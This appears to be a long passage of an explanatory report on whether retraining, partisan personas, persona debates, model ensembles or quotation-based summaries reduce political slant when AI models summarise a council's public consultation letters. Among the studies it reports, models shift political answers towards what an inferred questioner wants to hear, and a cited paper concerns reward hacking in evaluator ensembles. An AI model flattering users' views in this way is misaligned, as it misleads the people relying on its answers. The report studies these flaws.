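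The most successful retraining was on chatbot answers and used another model as the judge. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then rated the trained model's answers by where they fell between the two. Answers in the middle earned the highest reward. Rewarding balance alone would teach the model to hedge, so the researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score. When GPT-5.5 rather than Gemini graded the answers, the trained model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent on consistent framing and from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent on helpfulness.

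The clearest case of training doing better than an instruction comes from a paper that also tested Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness with Claude models. The instructions made framing more consistent but reduced helpfulness by about as much. According to the paper, however, the trained model will treat the wrong point as the middle if the left-leaning and right-leaning training examples aren't equally partisan.

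### Cost, checking and new topics

With two levels of staging, Eastmere would send a model 1,005 requests instead of one: 1,000 for the notes, four for the themes and one for the summary. It could probably afford this, since the British government's Consult tool handled a much larger consultation cheaply. Staging also works with any commercial model.

Retraining can also take little computing power. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each used a single graphics processor. Training data are harder to obtain. FairPO needed 1,000 labelled sets of documents for each kind of material, and NeutraSum needed over 3,000 expert summaries. The experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and a council that retrained one of these might get worse summaries than it would from a current commercial model without retraining.

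A staged pipeline is much easier to check than a retrained model. If the summary doesn't mention that people in wheelchairs can't reach the pharmacy, staff can look up the note on that comment and see whether the point was lost in the note or when the notes were merged. Staff need to check the notes too, since Kim and colleagues found that models lose meaning even when they summarise one comment at a time. Retraining leaves no such record, so staff can only test what the model writes.

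Staging doesn't depend on training examples from particular topics, but the steps have to suit the material. Cunningham, Cross and Greene cite earlier research in which staging improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of every other kind of text tested. They think their own version worked because its notes follow the structure of political argument. Residents' comments are less structured than speeches in parliament, so Eastmere's notes would also need to record personal experience and strength of feeling.

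It is less clear whether the gains from retraining carry over to new topics. Li and colleagues tested FairPO on the topics they had trained it on, and NeutraSum's training and test articles came from the same collection of US news. The gains from consistency training did carry over to a separate set of requests, where even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent, but these requests were also mostly about US politics.

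Retraining can also change a model's political answers by accident. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal US sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both models' political answers moved well away from the original model's, in similar ways and without a clear liberal or conservative direction. A council that retrains a model, even just to write in the house style, should test it for slant again before using it on a consultation.

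## Can simulated voices from each side balance a summary?

Persona conditioning means telling a model to write or judge as a particular kind of person, such as a conservative voter. It needs no training and seems an easy way to balance a summary. A model can summarise the comments once as a conservative and once as a progressive, then merge the two versions. Or it can write one draft, criticise it from each side and revise it. If the two voices lean equally far in opposite directions, the leans should cancel out.

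*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a news-writing system with a similar merging step. The system takes a Reddit discussion, has GPT-4o produce reasons for agreeing and disagreeing, and summarises each side separately. It then merges the summaries under an instruction to give both sides equal room and remove emotionally charged phrases. In a consultation, that instruction would risk creating false balance and understating people's anger. The paper's main scores for the merged summaries come from a grammar checker and measure fluency, so they don't show whether the merging produced balance.

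The method works only if the personas say what real people on each side would say, opposite personas are equally strong, and each persona gets the right weight in the merged text. There is evidence on all three points, and most of it is discouraging.

### Do personas say what real people say?

The best test on public input is in *DOCKET*, which draws on 42.3 million comments on US federal rules. For each of 558 dockets, or rulemaking files, the researchers gave models the provisions of a proposed rule, without the comments, and asked what the public was likely to submit. They had already split the real comments into claims, each a single point about a provision. A judge model checked which generated claims made the same point as a real one. A person who assessed 52 of the same cases without seeing the judge's decisions agreed with it on 86.5 per cent of them.

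The researchers then ran the task seven more times for each docket and pooled the results. In each run the model wrote as a different kind of commenter: a company or trade association, a labour union, an advocacy group, an expert body, a state or local government agency, a law firm, or an individual citizen. The table shows what changed for four of the five models.

| Model | Real claims the model also made (%) | Model's claims that matched a real one (%) | Claims written |
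|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0 → 53.8 | 20.5 → 21.0 | 14,584 → 55,358 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.4 → 58.7 | 19.6 → 19.8 | 26,139 → 84,490 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 → 60.4 | 18.1 → 20.3 | 29,183 → 92,485 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3 → 45.6 | 30.3 → 32.5 | 30,112 → 16,653 |

The personas increased coverage, the share of real claims that the models matched, by 12 to 27 percentage points. But the three GPT models wrote more than three times as many claims with personas as without, and more guesses will produce more matches. The share of generated claims that matched a real one rose by at most 2.2 points. For GPT-5, unmatched claims rose from about 44 per docket to about 136. Llama 3.3 matched more real claims while writing about half as many claims as it did without personas, so volume can't explain its gain.

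A persona changes the model's position on an issue more than it changes which issues the model covers. Personas matched claims from their own group at 1.04 to 1.15 times the chance rate, and claims from other groups at 1.03 to 1.07 times, so there was little sign that they reflected each group's particular concerns. Their effect on the model's position was much larger. When GPT-5 and a real union addressed the same point, the government persona agreed with the union 76 per cent of the time and the individual persona 51 per cent.

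For example, about three quarters of the real union claims concerned safety, compared with 6 per cent of the claims models generated when simulating unions. The simulated claims were mostly about procedure and cost, even though the union persona's description listed worker safety first.

Even with personas, four of the five models agreed with labour unions less than with any other group, and in the fifth, unions tied for last. This may not be political slant, because other commenters also tend to disagree with unions. The paper's main text concludes that models disagree with unions even more than other commenters do, but a comparison in its appendix, using comments from other dockets, finds that models are no more opposed. The researchers wanted to compare people commenting on the same rule, but they had too few union comments.

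This evidence covers writing comments, not summarising them. A model given Eastmere's 1,000 letters doesn't have to guess what residents think about closing the shopping street, so it should do far better than one claim in five. But telling it to write as a shopkeeper may lead it to guess anyway. Once the model merges the drafts, a reader can't tell which arguments came from the letters and which came from the model's assumptions about shopkeepers.

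The researchers think the models lacked information, and another of their experiments supports this. When they gave GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules, 24.7 per cent of its claims matched real ones, compared with 20.3 per cent when it used personas. A consultation already has the best information available, which is the letters themselves.

### Why partisan personas become caricatures

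Personas can also exaggerate the views they do get right. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from respondents to a large US election survey. They turned each person's answers into statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", along with lists of people and groups the persona loved or hated. When the personas answered a standard questionnaire about the two parties, they were more polarised than the people they represented.

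The researchers then placed the personas on a simulated version of Twitter. Personas with full descriptions split almost completely into two partisan networks, and adding hobbies and other non-political details made no difference. When the researchers removed the love and hate lists, the party label and the past vote, but kept the ideology and the list of issues each persona cared about, ties between the parties became nearly as common as in studies of real Twitter users.

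Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the way survey answers become instructions. Surveys collect people's positions even on things they rarely think about. In a persona, each answer becomes a permanent instruction with the same weight as the others. A real conservative in Eastmere may write about parking without thinking about party politics, but telling a model to be a conservative implies that politics is what matters.

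Personas also make each side look too uniform. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that simulated publics were more polarised than real survey respondents but less varied within each party. Adding random noise to the answers didn't fix this. In Eastmere, the conservative who wants the street closed so her children can walk to school could easily be missing from both drafts because she fits neither persona.

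Describing the simulated person in more detail can help. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between answering as members of a group would and answering as outsiders imagine they would. The difference matters because people often misjudge their opponents. US partisans, for example, overestimate how willing the other party is to undermine democracy. Models given short labels such as "Republican" tended to answer as outsiders imagine members would.

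Kang and colleagues instead had models generate long life stories by answering interview questions, while another model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. Personas with these stories gave answers up to 87 per cent closer to real people's than personas from earlier methods did. This could help simulate a survey, but the stories are also invented, so even a convincing simulated shopkeeper is no evidence of what Eastmere's shopkeepers wrote.

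### Are opposite personas equally strong?

The matching prompts "You are a progressive" and "You are a conservative" may not have symmetrical effects, because most models aren't politically centrist by default.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models political questions in April 2026, changing only what the questioner said about themselves. One version began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another used "progressive Democrat", and a third gave no identity. For 500 survey questions that divide the US parties, the researchers checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents.

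| Questioner | Answers closer to Democrats (%, range across models) |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93 |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43 |

By the study's main measure of distance, the models moved 8.0 times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. The gap is smaller in the percentages above, which shifted 28 to 62 points for the conservative and 10 to 17 for the progressive, but all six models moved further for the conservative.

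Much of the difference is probably a ceiling effect, since a model that already answers like a Democrat three quarters of the time has little room to move left. The models that initially leaned furthest left also moved furthest right for the conservative questioner. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner's identity wasn't given, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time, not far below the 87 per cent for an openly progressive questioner. So the models seem to treat an unidentified questioner as fairly progressive.

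The experiment varied who was asking, not which persona the model adopted, so it is only indirect evidence about personas. If personas behave similarly, a council that merges default, progressive and conservative drafts will combine two left-leaning drafts with one right-leaning one. Leaving out the default draft would help but might not be enough. Averaging the progressive and conservative rows gives each model a figure between 50 per cent closer to Democrats, which is balanced, and 68 per cent, which is clearly left-leaning.

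The wording of a persona also affects how far it shifts a model. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that personas moved models across much of the political spectrum, and that the distance depended on the persona and the size of the model. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, long descriptions usually pushed larger models further from their default position than short labels did. If Eastmere's staff write a paragraph about a struggling shopkeeper and one line about a cyclist, they may unintentionally make the shopkeeper's voice stronger.

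The choice of terms also matters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Replacing one side's preferred term with the other's in an otherwise identical question reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of cases for open models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. A model could therefore write different drafts for a "safe streets campaigner" and an "anti-car activist", even if both labels describe the same resident.

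A persona also doesn't stop a model from being swayed by the user's views. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, showed models short news items with evidence for both sides. They then added a first-person argument, a description of the user's political type, or both. Five of the models also received a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona changed the model's starting position but had little effect on how far the user's opinion or identity then shifted it.

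A letter to the council is more or less a first-person argument, so a model playing a conservative may be pulled towards whichever letters it has just read, much as it would be without the persona. An aide who mentions their own opinion in the request could also pull every persona in the same direction, and merging the drafts wouldn't correct that.

### What happens when the personas argue?

Some systems have the personas debate before the model writes a final version, in the hope that each side will expose the other's weak points and omissions. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had Republican, Democrat and neutral personas debate climate change, gun violence, illegal immigration and abortion. The neutral persona was described only as an American, and the two partisans tried to persuade it. Each debate had opening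 statements, ten rounds and closing statements. After each round, a separate model scored each persona's attitude from 1 to 7.

The Republican personas drifted towards the Democrats during the debates, while the Democratic personas mostly stayed where they were. The neutral personas ended up closer to the Democrats. An earlier study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which had its personas rate their own attitudes, also found a drift to the left, so changing the judge didn't remove the pattern.

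Speaking order also had a statistically significant effect on scores for three of the four topics. All three personas began further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. This effect had mostly disappeared by the closing statements.

Bandaru and colleagues also ran debates among personas from the same party, and on some topics the personas' positions became stronger as they debated. Taubenfeld and colleagues had not found this. The models in both studies are small or old, and newer ones may stay in role better.

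These debates drew on the models' own knowledge, with no public comments to report. Still, they give Eastmere a good reason not to summarise the end of a debate. Suppose the persona for the 700 opponents begins by demanding that the council drop the plan and, after ten rounds, accepts a trial closure. The summary would then record a compromise that no resident agreed to. It would be safer to have each persona write separately, without seeing what the others wrote. (Using different models for the different voices might reduce the shared drift, but only if the models don't all lean the same way.)

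### How much should each persona count?

*DOCKET* gave each of its seven personas one run and weighted the results equally. The researchers chose this method because it is simple to interpret, but they note that it doesn't match the real commenters, about 60 per cent of whom were individuals. A summary made the same way could badly misreport opinion even if every persona were perfectly accurate.

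Suppose that residents writing for themselves sent 800 of Eastmere's 1,000 comments, and six kinds of organisation sent the rest.

| Group | Comments | Opposed to the closure | Opposed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual residents | 800 | 600 | 75 |
| Businesses | 60 | 50 | 83 |
| Campaign groups | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| Public bodies | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Law firms | 30 | 18 | 60 |
| Bus drivers' union | 20 | 15 | 75 |
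| Expert bodies | 20 | 4 | 20 |

Overall, 700 people, or 70 per cent, oppose the closure. Suppose a model writes as each group in turn, reports its views exactly, and gives each group a seventh of the summary. The share of the summary opposing the closure is then the average of the last column, about 50 per cent. Readers would see a tie instead of a majority of more than two to one, even though each group's views were reported accurately.

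Residents' share of the voices has fallen from 80 per cent to 14 per cent, and each comment from the bus drivers' union counts 40 times as much as a resident's. The result also depends on how the council divides people into groups. If it splits businesses into shops and restaurants, and both oppose the closure at the same rate as businesses did before, the opposing share rises to about 55 per cent, even with no new comments.

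Running each persona the same number of times doesn't guarantee them equal space in the pooled list. In *DOCKET*, the individual and advocacy personas tended to write 10 to 20 claims per docket, while the law firm persona wrote 15 to 30. The law firm persona therefore had more influence on the list, because the model makes more separate points when it writes like a lawyer. Eastmere could cap the number of points for each persona, but that would only make the weights equal, not proportional.

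Giving each group equal space can still be sensible, as long as the summary also reports how many comments each group made. To weight the groups in proportion, the council first has to count the real comments, because simulated personas can't provide those numbers.

### Giving each real document a speaker

Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, keep the idea of a panel with different voices but tie every voice to a real document. Each "speaker" is the same model, given passages from one document and no invented identity. The system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether law school is worth the cost, in five steps:

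1. The program finds the passages in each document that are most relevant to the question, and the model uses them to plan a few topics.
2. For each topic, a moderator (another call to the model) chooses the documents that have something to say and writes a separate question for each one.
3. Each speaker receives the three passages in its document that best fit its question, and lists the reasons they give for answering yes or no.
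4. The program adds these reasons to an outline, with the topic, the side and the document's number.
5. The model turns the outline into a summary with one paragraph per topic, and cites the documents it used.

Balepur and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 473 sets of about ten documents each, taken from web pages and from sources that users of a debate website had collected. They measured coverage as the share of documents that the summary cited. For balance, they compared the yes/no split among the cited documents with an even split and with the split among all the documents in the set. The table below shows the results for three-paragraph summaries of the debate sources, where a distance of zero means the two splits are identical.

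| Method | Documents cited in the summary (%) | Documents cited per paragraph (%) | Distance from an even split | Distance from the documents' own split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59 | 28 | 0.209 | 0.179 |
| Summarise each document, then merge | 79 | 36 | 0.091 | 0.037 |
| One speaker per document | 87 | 61 | 0.070 | 0.024 |

Most of the improvement in the whole summary's balance comes from summarising each document separately, as in staged summarisation. The speakers and the outline help most within paragraphs, where they raise the share of documents cited from 36 to 61 per cent. That matters to an official who reads only the paragraph on parking. People comparing the summaries rated the method with speakers and an outline 4.03 out of 5 for balance, against 3.55 for a single prompt, and found the two about equally readable.

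When the researchers put all the speakers into one prompt instead of keeping them apart, each topic in the outline drew on 46 per cent of the debate documents, down from 78 per cent, and contained fewer than half as many reasons.

The method could improve equal and proportional representation together because the sets were already fairly even, with an average split of 62 to 38, compared with Eastmere's 70 to 30. The measures also count citations, not space or wording, so one vague sentence that cites five letters would score well on coverage. The speakers correctly labelled a reason as a yes or a no only about 80 per cent of the time.

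The method would need some changes for a consultation. To save money, the moderator leaves out documents that seem irrelevant to a topic, but doing this with public comments could introduce selection slant. In the researchers' tests, letting every speaker respond increased the share of documents cited. Doing so for Eastmere would take 3,000 requests for three topics, or more if the letters raise more topics. Nobody has tested the method on a thousand short letters, many of which make the same point.

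Unlike a summary, the outline can cite most of the letters in a set of 1,000. It records the side and the source document for each reason, so staff could count how many letters make each argument and give the arguments space in proportion. They could also check a sample of the labels, and would need to if the labels were 80 per cent accurate.

Invented personas could still help staff find what a summary has left out. Staff could ask a model to write as a shopkeeper or a wheelchair user and list objections that person might raise. They could then look for each objection in the letters. An objection that appears in the letters but not in the summary is an omission to fix. If no letter raises the objection, it should stay out of the summary, however plausible it sounds.

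## Do several models together cancel out each other's slant?

If one model's summary of the public's letters leans left, a council could combine the results of several models, known as an ensemble. It can average the models' scores, let them vote on how to label each letter, or have another model merge their summaries. This removes many of the mistakes that differ from one model to the next, but not a lean that the models share, and most models share a lean on politics.

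### What an average leaves behind

Suppose five models each summarise Eastmere's 1,000 comments on closing the shopping street, and staff score the slant of each summary. A score of zero means the summary is faithful to the comments, a negative score means it tilts left, and a positive score means it tilts right. The scores are −4, −3, −3, −2 and +2.

The mean score is −2. Each score is the sum of that shared −2 and a part that belongs to one model alone: −2, −1, −1, 0 and +4. These individual parts add up to zero, so they disappear from the average, but the −2 remains because it is in every score. Each model's slant can be written as *c* + *u*, where *c* is the shared part and *u* is the model's own. Adding more models of the same kind brings the average of *u* closer to zero but does not change *c*.

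Other ways of combining the five models do worse. The median is −3, because it ignores how far the one right-leaning model is from the rest. A majority vote goes the way the other four lean on every close call, because they outvote the right-leaning model.

Even the mean is no closer to neutral than two of the five models were on their own. To bring it to zero, the council would have to give the model at +2 a weight of 60 per cent, and that model's own mistakes would then dominate the result.

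### Voting works if the mistakes fall on different letters

A vote on labels can remove a one-sided error that an average of scores would keep. Suppose each of five models mislabels a tenth of Eastmere's 700 opponents as supporters and makes no mistakes the other way. Each would report 370 supporters instead of 300.

If five models each misread letters at random, three or more will misread the same letter less than 1 per cent of the time. A majority vote then mislabels about six opponents instead of 70, even though all five models err in the same direction. But if all five misread the same 70 letters, perhaps because the writers were sarcastic, the majority vote again gives 370 supporters.

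The value of a panel depends on how much its members' errors coincide. The usual measure is the effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

Take *k* judges whose errors have the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help to predict another's, and 1 means that they match perfectly. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by *k*²:

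σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The number of independent votes that nine judges are worth falls from nine to one as the correlation between them, ρ, rises from zero to one. For a given ρ, adding more judges raises this number towards 1/ρ but never above it.

Variance measures how much errors change from one text to the next, so a constant lean doesn't affect it. Afrin and Shihab (2026) therefore treat constant errors separately from varying ones in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. A panel that scored every letter two points too far left could have many effective votes and still be slanted.

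### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two tests, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three tests had 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled, and the majority's label counted as correct. In a fourth test, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

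In the first test the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The last column of the table shows how the same nine models did in a simulation where their errors were independent.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel correct (%) | Best single model correct (%) | Independent panel correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
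| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| More plausible hypothesis | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Better chatbot answer | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The panel beat its best member only once, by a margin that could easily be chance. This comparison slightly understates the value of a panel, because nobody can tell which model is best without knowing the correct answers. In the first test the nine models averaged 67.5 per cent, so the panel was 4.5 points better, on average, than a model picked at random. A council that can't test its models therefore gains something from a panel, but one that has people label a few hundred of its own letters may do better with the model that scores highest on them.

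The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. In the first test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

Kohli tried to recover the lost accuracy with better ways of combining the votes. Giving more weight to the more accurate models added 0.2 points in the first test and nothing in the others. A standard method that estimates each model's pattern of errors without knowing the correct answers did worse than a plain majority vote in the first test and closed about a tenth of the gap to an independent panel in the third. Weighting the models by their correlations closed a fifth of the gap in the fourth test but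 did worse than a plain majority vote in the third. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which made the problem worse.

Other methods may do better. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested 16 ensembles on three datasets, and its own methods were the most accurate every time. But higher accuracy doesn't mean the remaining errors are politically balanced.

None of Kohli's tests was political, so the results don't show which party shared mistakes would favour, but they do show that shared mistakes can lean one way. In the first test, just over half of the errors on items that all nine models got wrong came from marking a contradiction where people saw none. A similar tendency in labelling letters could make a panel of models overcount opponents.

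### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Combining several models cancels out some of their slant, but less than one might hope. In Kohli's first test, pairs of models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

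Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A council that picks the best model from each company may therefore get a less independent panel than it expects. Shared errors also make it less effective to have one model choose the best of several summaries, because the judging model tends to accept mistakes it would make itself.

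The same researchers simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. Still, if 20 models each picked the best quarter of Eastmere's letters, many letters would probably never be picked.

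Forecasting is an example of a shared lean as well as shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent votes. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

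All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Their average would be 11 points too high, which is worse than Claude alone. These models are old now, but more accurate models tend to share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

Lowering the correlation doesn't always help much either, because how often two models are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used small classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 models. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the two models in a mixed pair still both accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another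 type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Even quite different kinds of AI may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

### The political leans that models share

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on politics. The researchers had 11 models from five countries write about 14 topics in 16 languages, producing about 74,000 texts. For each topic and language, each model wrote arguments for a position, arguments against it, and neutral texts. A judge model then compared 12,318 pairs of opposing texts, using a version of Anthropic's test for even-handedness.

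The judge found 14.5 per cent of the pairs uneven. For every model, the uneven pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change. Between 60 and 75 per cent of pairs on those topics passed, compared with more than 82 per cent on each of the others. In uneven pairs, the better text argued for the position 11.5 times as often as against it. All 11 models leaned this way, including Grok, which is usually the exception to the liberal lean.

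On these three topics, arguing "for" meant supporting gender policies, migration flows and environmental policies, which the left tends to favour more than the right in the United States and Europe. But "for" doesn't always mean "left", and the study didn't place the texts on a left–right scale. Models may also find it easier to argue for things than against them, though that alone wouldn't explain why the gap was so much larger on immigration than on topics such as defence.

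The models slanted the same way, but to very different degrees. The text arguing for the position was better in 30.2 per cent of pairs from Aya-Expanse, a model by the Canadian company Cohere, and in 0.4 per cent from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The average was 13.4 per cent, so choosing the most even-handed model would have reduced the slant far more than pooling all 11. The percentages are uncertain because Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge and no person graded the pairs. Gemini was slightly harder on its own texts than two other judges were. One of those judges passed 97 per cent of a sample in which Gemini passed 86 per cent. All three agreed on the topics and direction of the slant.

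Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where each model's neutral texts fell between its texts for and against. They found that 88 per cent of the variation was among texts by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mainly because the requests were worded differently. Of the rest, the language of the request explained 62 per cent and the choice of model only 12 per cent. This suggests that Eastmere might get steadier results by giving one model ten differently worded instructions than by giving ten models the same instruction. The study covered only essays and reports, so the council would have to check whether the same is true of summaries.

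Models also share leans when they label text that somebody else wrote. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences and asked seven models how positive each sentence was about the person named. The models rated sentences about left-wing and centrist politicians more positively than otherwise identical sentences about right-wing and far-right politicians. This bias appeared in all six languages tested and was stronger in the larger models.

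A vote among those seven models would mostly reproduce the bias. Replacing the politicians' names with invented ones made the answers more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. If Eastmere's letters mention the mayor, staff could hide the name from the model that labels the letters' tone, then restore it for the summary.

A panel of models could partly balance out labelling errors that differ between them. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found, for example, that some models avoid applying harmful labels while others apply them too often. But all three models it tested made strong political stances look more neutral than they were. Combining models won't correct an error they all make, such as turning "furious" into "concerned".

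Models share slants when they process public input too. Most of the models in *DOCKET* agreed least with labour unions and most with government commenters. Every model in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* under-represented minority opinions, so averaging their outputs wouldn't correct that either.

### Choosing models that lean in opposite directions

The arithmetic is much kinder to an ensemble when its members lean in opposite directions. Models at −3 and +3 average zero.

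*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) deliberately created a group of models with opposed slants by training copies of RoBERTa, a small and now old model, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. Each copy was better at spotting hate speech and misinformation from the side it hadn't trained on, so the copies missed different things. Combining them improved detection, which is good evidence for using opposed models as detectors, but the study didn't test them on summarising.

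A council might find existing models that lean in opposite directions. When Huang and colleagues gave models balanced sets of news articles, the smaller Qwen models devoted 44 to 54 per cent of their summaries to left-leaning content, while the Llama models devoted 50 to 56 per cent to right-leaning content. Averaging one model from each family would bring the left and right shares closer together, but it would still under-represent the centre, as all the models did.

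To cancel out, the leans also have to be about equal in size on the topic, and upgrading a model could upset that balance. The largest Qwen model leaned to the centre-right, unlike the smaller ones.

Averaging is simple for numbers but not for prose. If one summary exaggerates the case for closing the street and another exaggerates the case against, a merged summary may contain both exaggerations. It would then treat the two sides equally but misreport both. The model that merges the summaries can also add its own slant.

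The best result for an ensemble on political text comes from *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 22 models scored arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* on a left–right scale, and 936 people compared pairs drawn from 100 of those arguments. The models' combined ranking agreed with the people's ranking at 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.78 for the best single model. On pairs where both the people and the models were confident, several single models did better than the ensembles.

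So an ensemble can help to place ambiguous arguments. But this test can't show that the ensemble was neutral, because the order would have been the same if all 22 models had put every argument ten points too far to the left.

Models with opposing leans may be more useful when the council keeps their results separate. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeats its scoring of news programmes with four other models that reportedly have different leans, including Grok and Gemini, to test whether its conclusions depend on one model. Eastmere could do the same with its count of opponents. If a left-leaning model finds 640 and a right-leaning one finds 760, averaging them to 700 would hide the difference of 120, which is the reason staff need to read some of the letters.

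### Using disagreement to decide what people read

No published study appears to have tested whether combining several models reduces political slant in summaries of public comments. The closest work on real comments, *When Models Disagree*, uses several models to find the comments that people should read. It analysed 1,260 comments on a US proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps.

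The four models were each about 93 to 96 per cent accurate at labelling comments as for or against. They differed far more on what the comments were about. When they could invent their own themes, all four agreed on both the theme and the position for only 1.4 per cent of comments. An expert's list of 17 categories raised this to 30 per cent. According to the paper, the list hides the disagreement without resolving it. The models chose the right category only 41 to 70 per cent of the time.

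With the list, the models disagreed about whether 110 of the comments were for or against, and they split three or four ways on the theme of another 156. Staff could read just those 266 comments instead of 1,260.

A person can also notice things the whole panel misses. The researchers had one person label 40 of the comments, look at the models' labels, and then revise. Nine of the 21 labels the person changed introduced an idea that was not among the initial labels. On a letter from rural Wisconsin, for example, the models wrote mostly about access to food, while the person thought the broader issue was food insecurity.

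Disagreement between models can't reveal an error that they all share. Suppose three models each rate the strength of a letter's opposition as 6 out of 10. The correct rating may be 6, or it may be 8 and all three models have underrated it. The scores are identical in both cases, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish them, so someone has to read the letter.

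Staff therefore need to read a random sample of the letters the models agree on, as well as those they disagree on. If 5 per cent of the agreed labels are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about five errors, too few to show whether they favour one side. A sample of 400 will contain about 20, enough to reveal a strong tilt.

A simple check can find some shared errors before anyone reads a letter. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. Eastmere could ask each model, in separate questions, whether a letter supports the closure and whether it opposes it. The check won't detect two models that consistently mistake an opponent for a supporter, and letters with mixed views would need a different question.

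An ensemble may also improve coverage if the council keeps every argument that any model lists, not just those that most models list. Suppose each of five models has a 30 per cent chance of listing a rare argument, such as the difficulty of reaching the pharmacy in a wheelchair. If the models miss it independently, it will appear on at least one list 83 per cent of the time, but on a majority of lists only 16 per cent of the time. The 83 per cent figure is probably lower in practice, because models tend to overlook the same things. The combined list will also include any arguments the models invent, so staff would have to find each argument in the letters before it went into the summary.

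## Do summaries built from exact quotations escape slant?

By building a summary from exact quotations, a council can make sure that every argument in it comes from a letter. This stops a model from inventing comments or softening the wording of real ones, but the model can still favour one side when it chooses what to quote.

### How exact matching works

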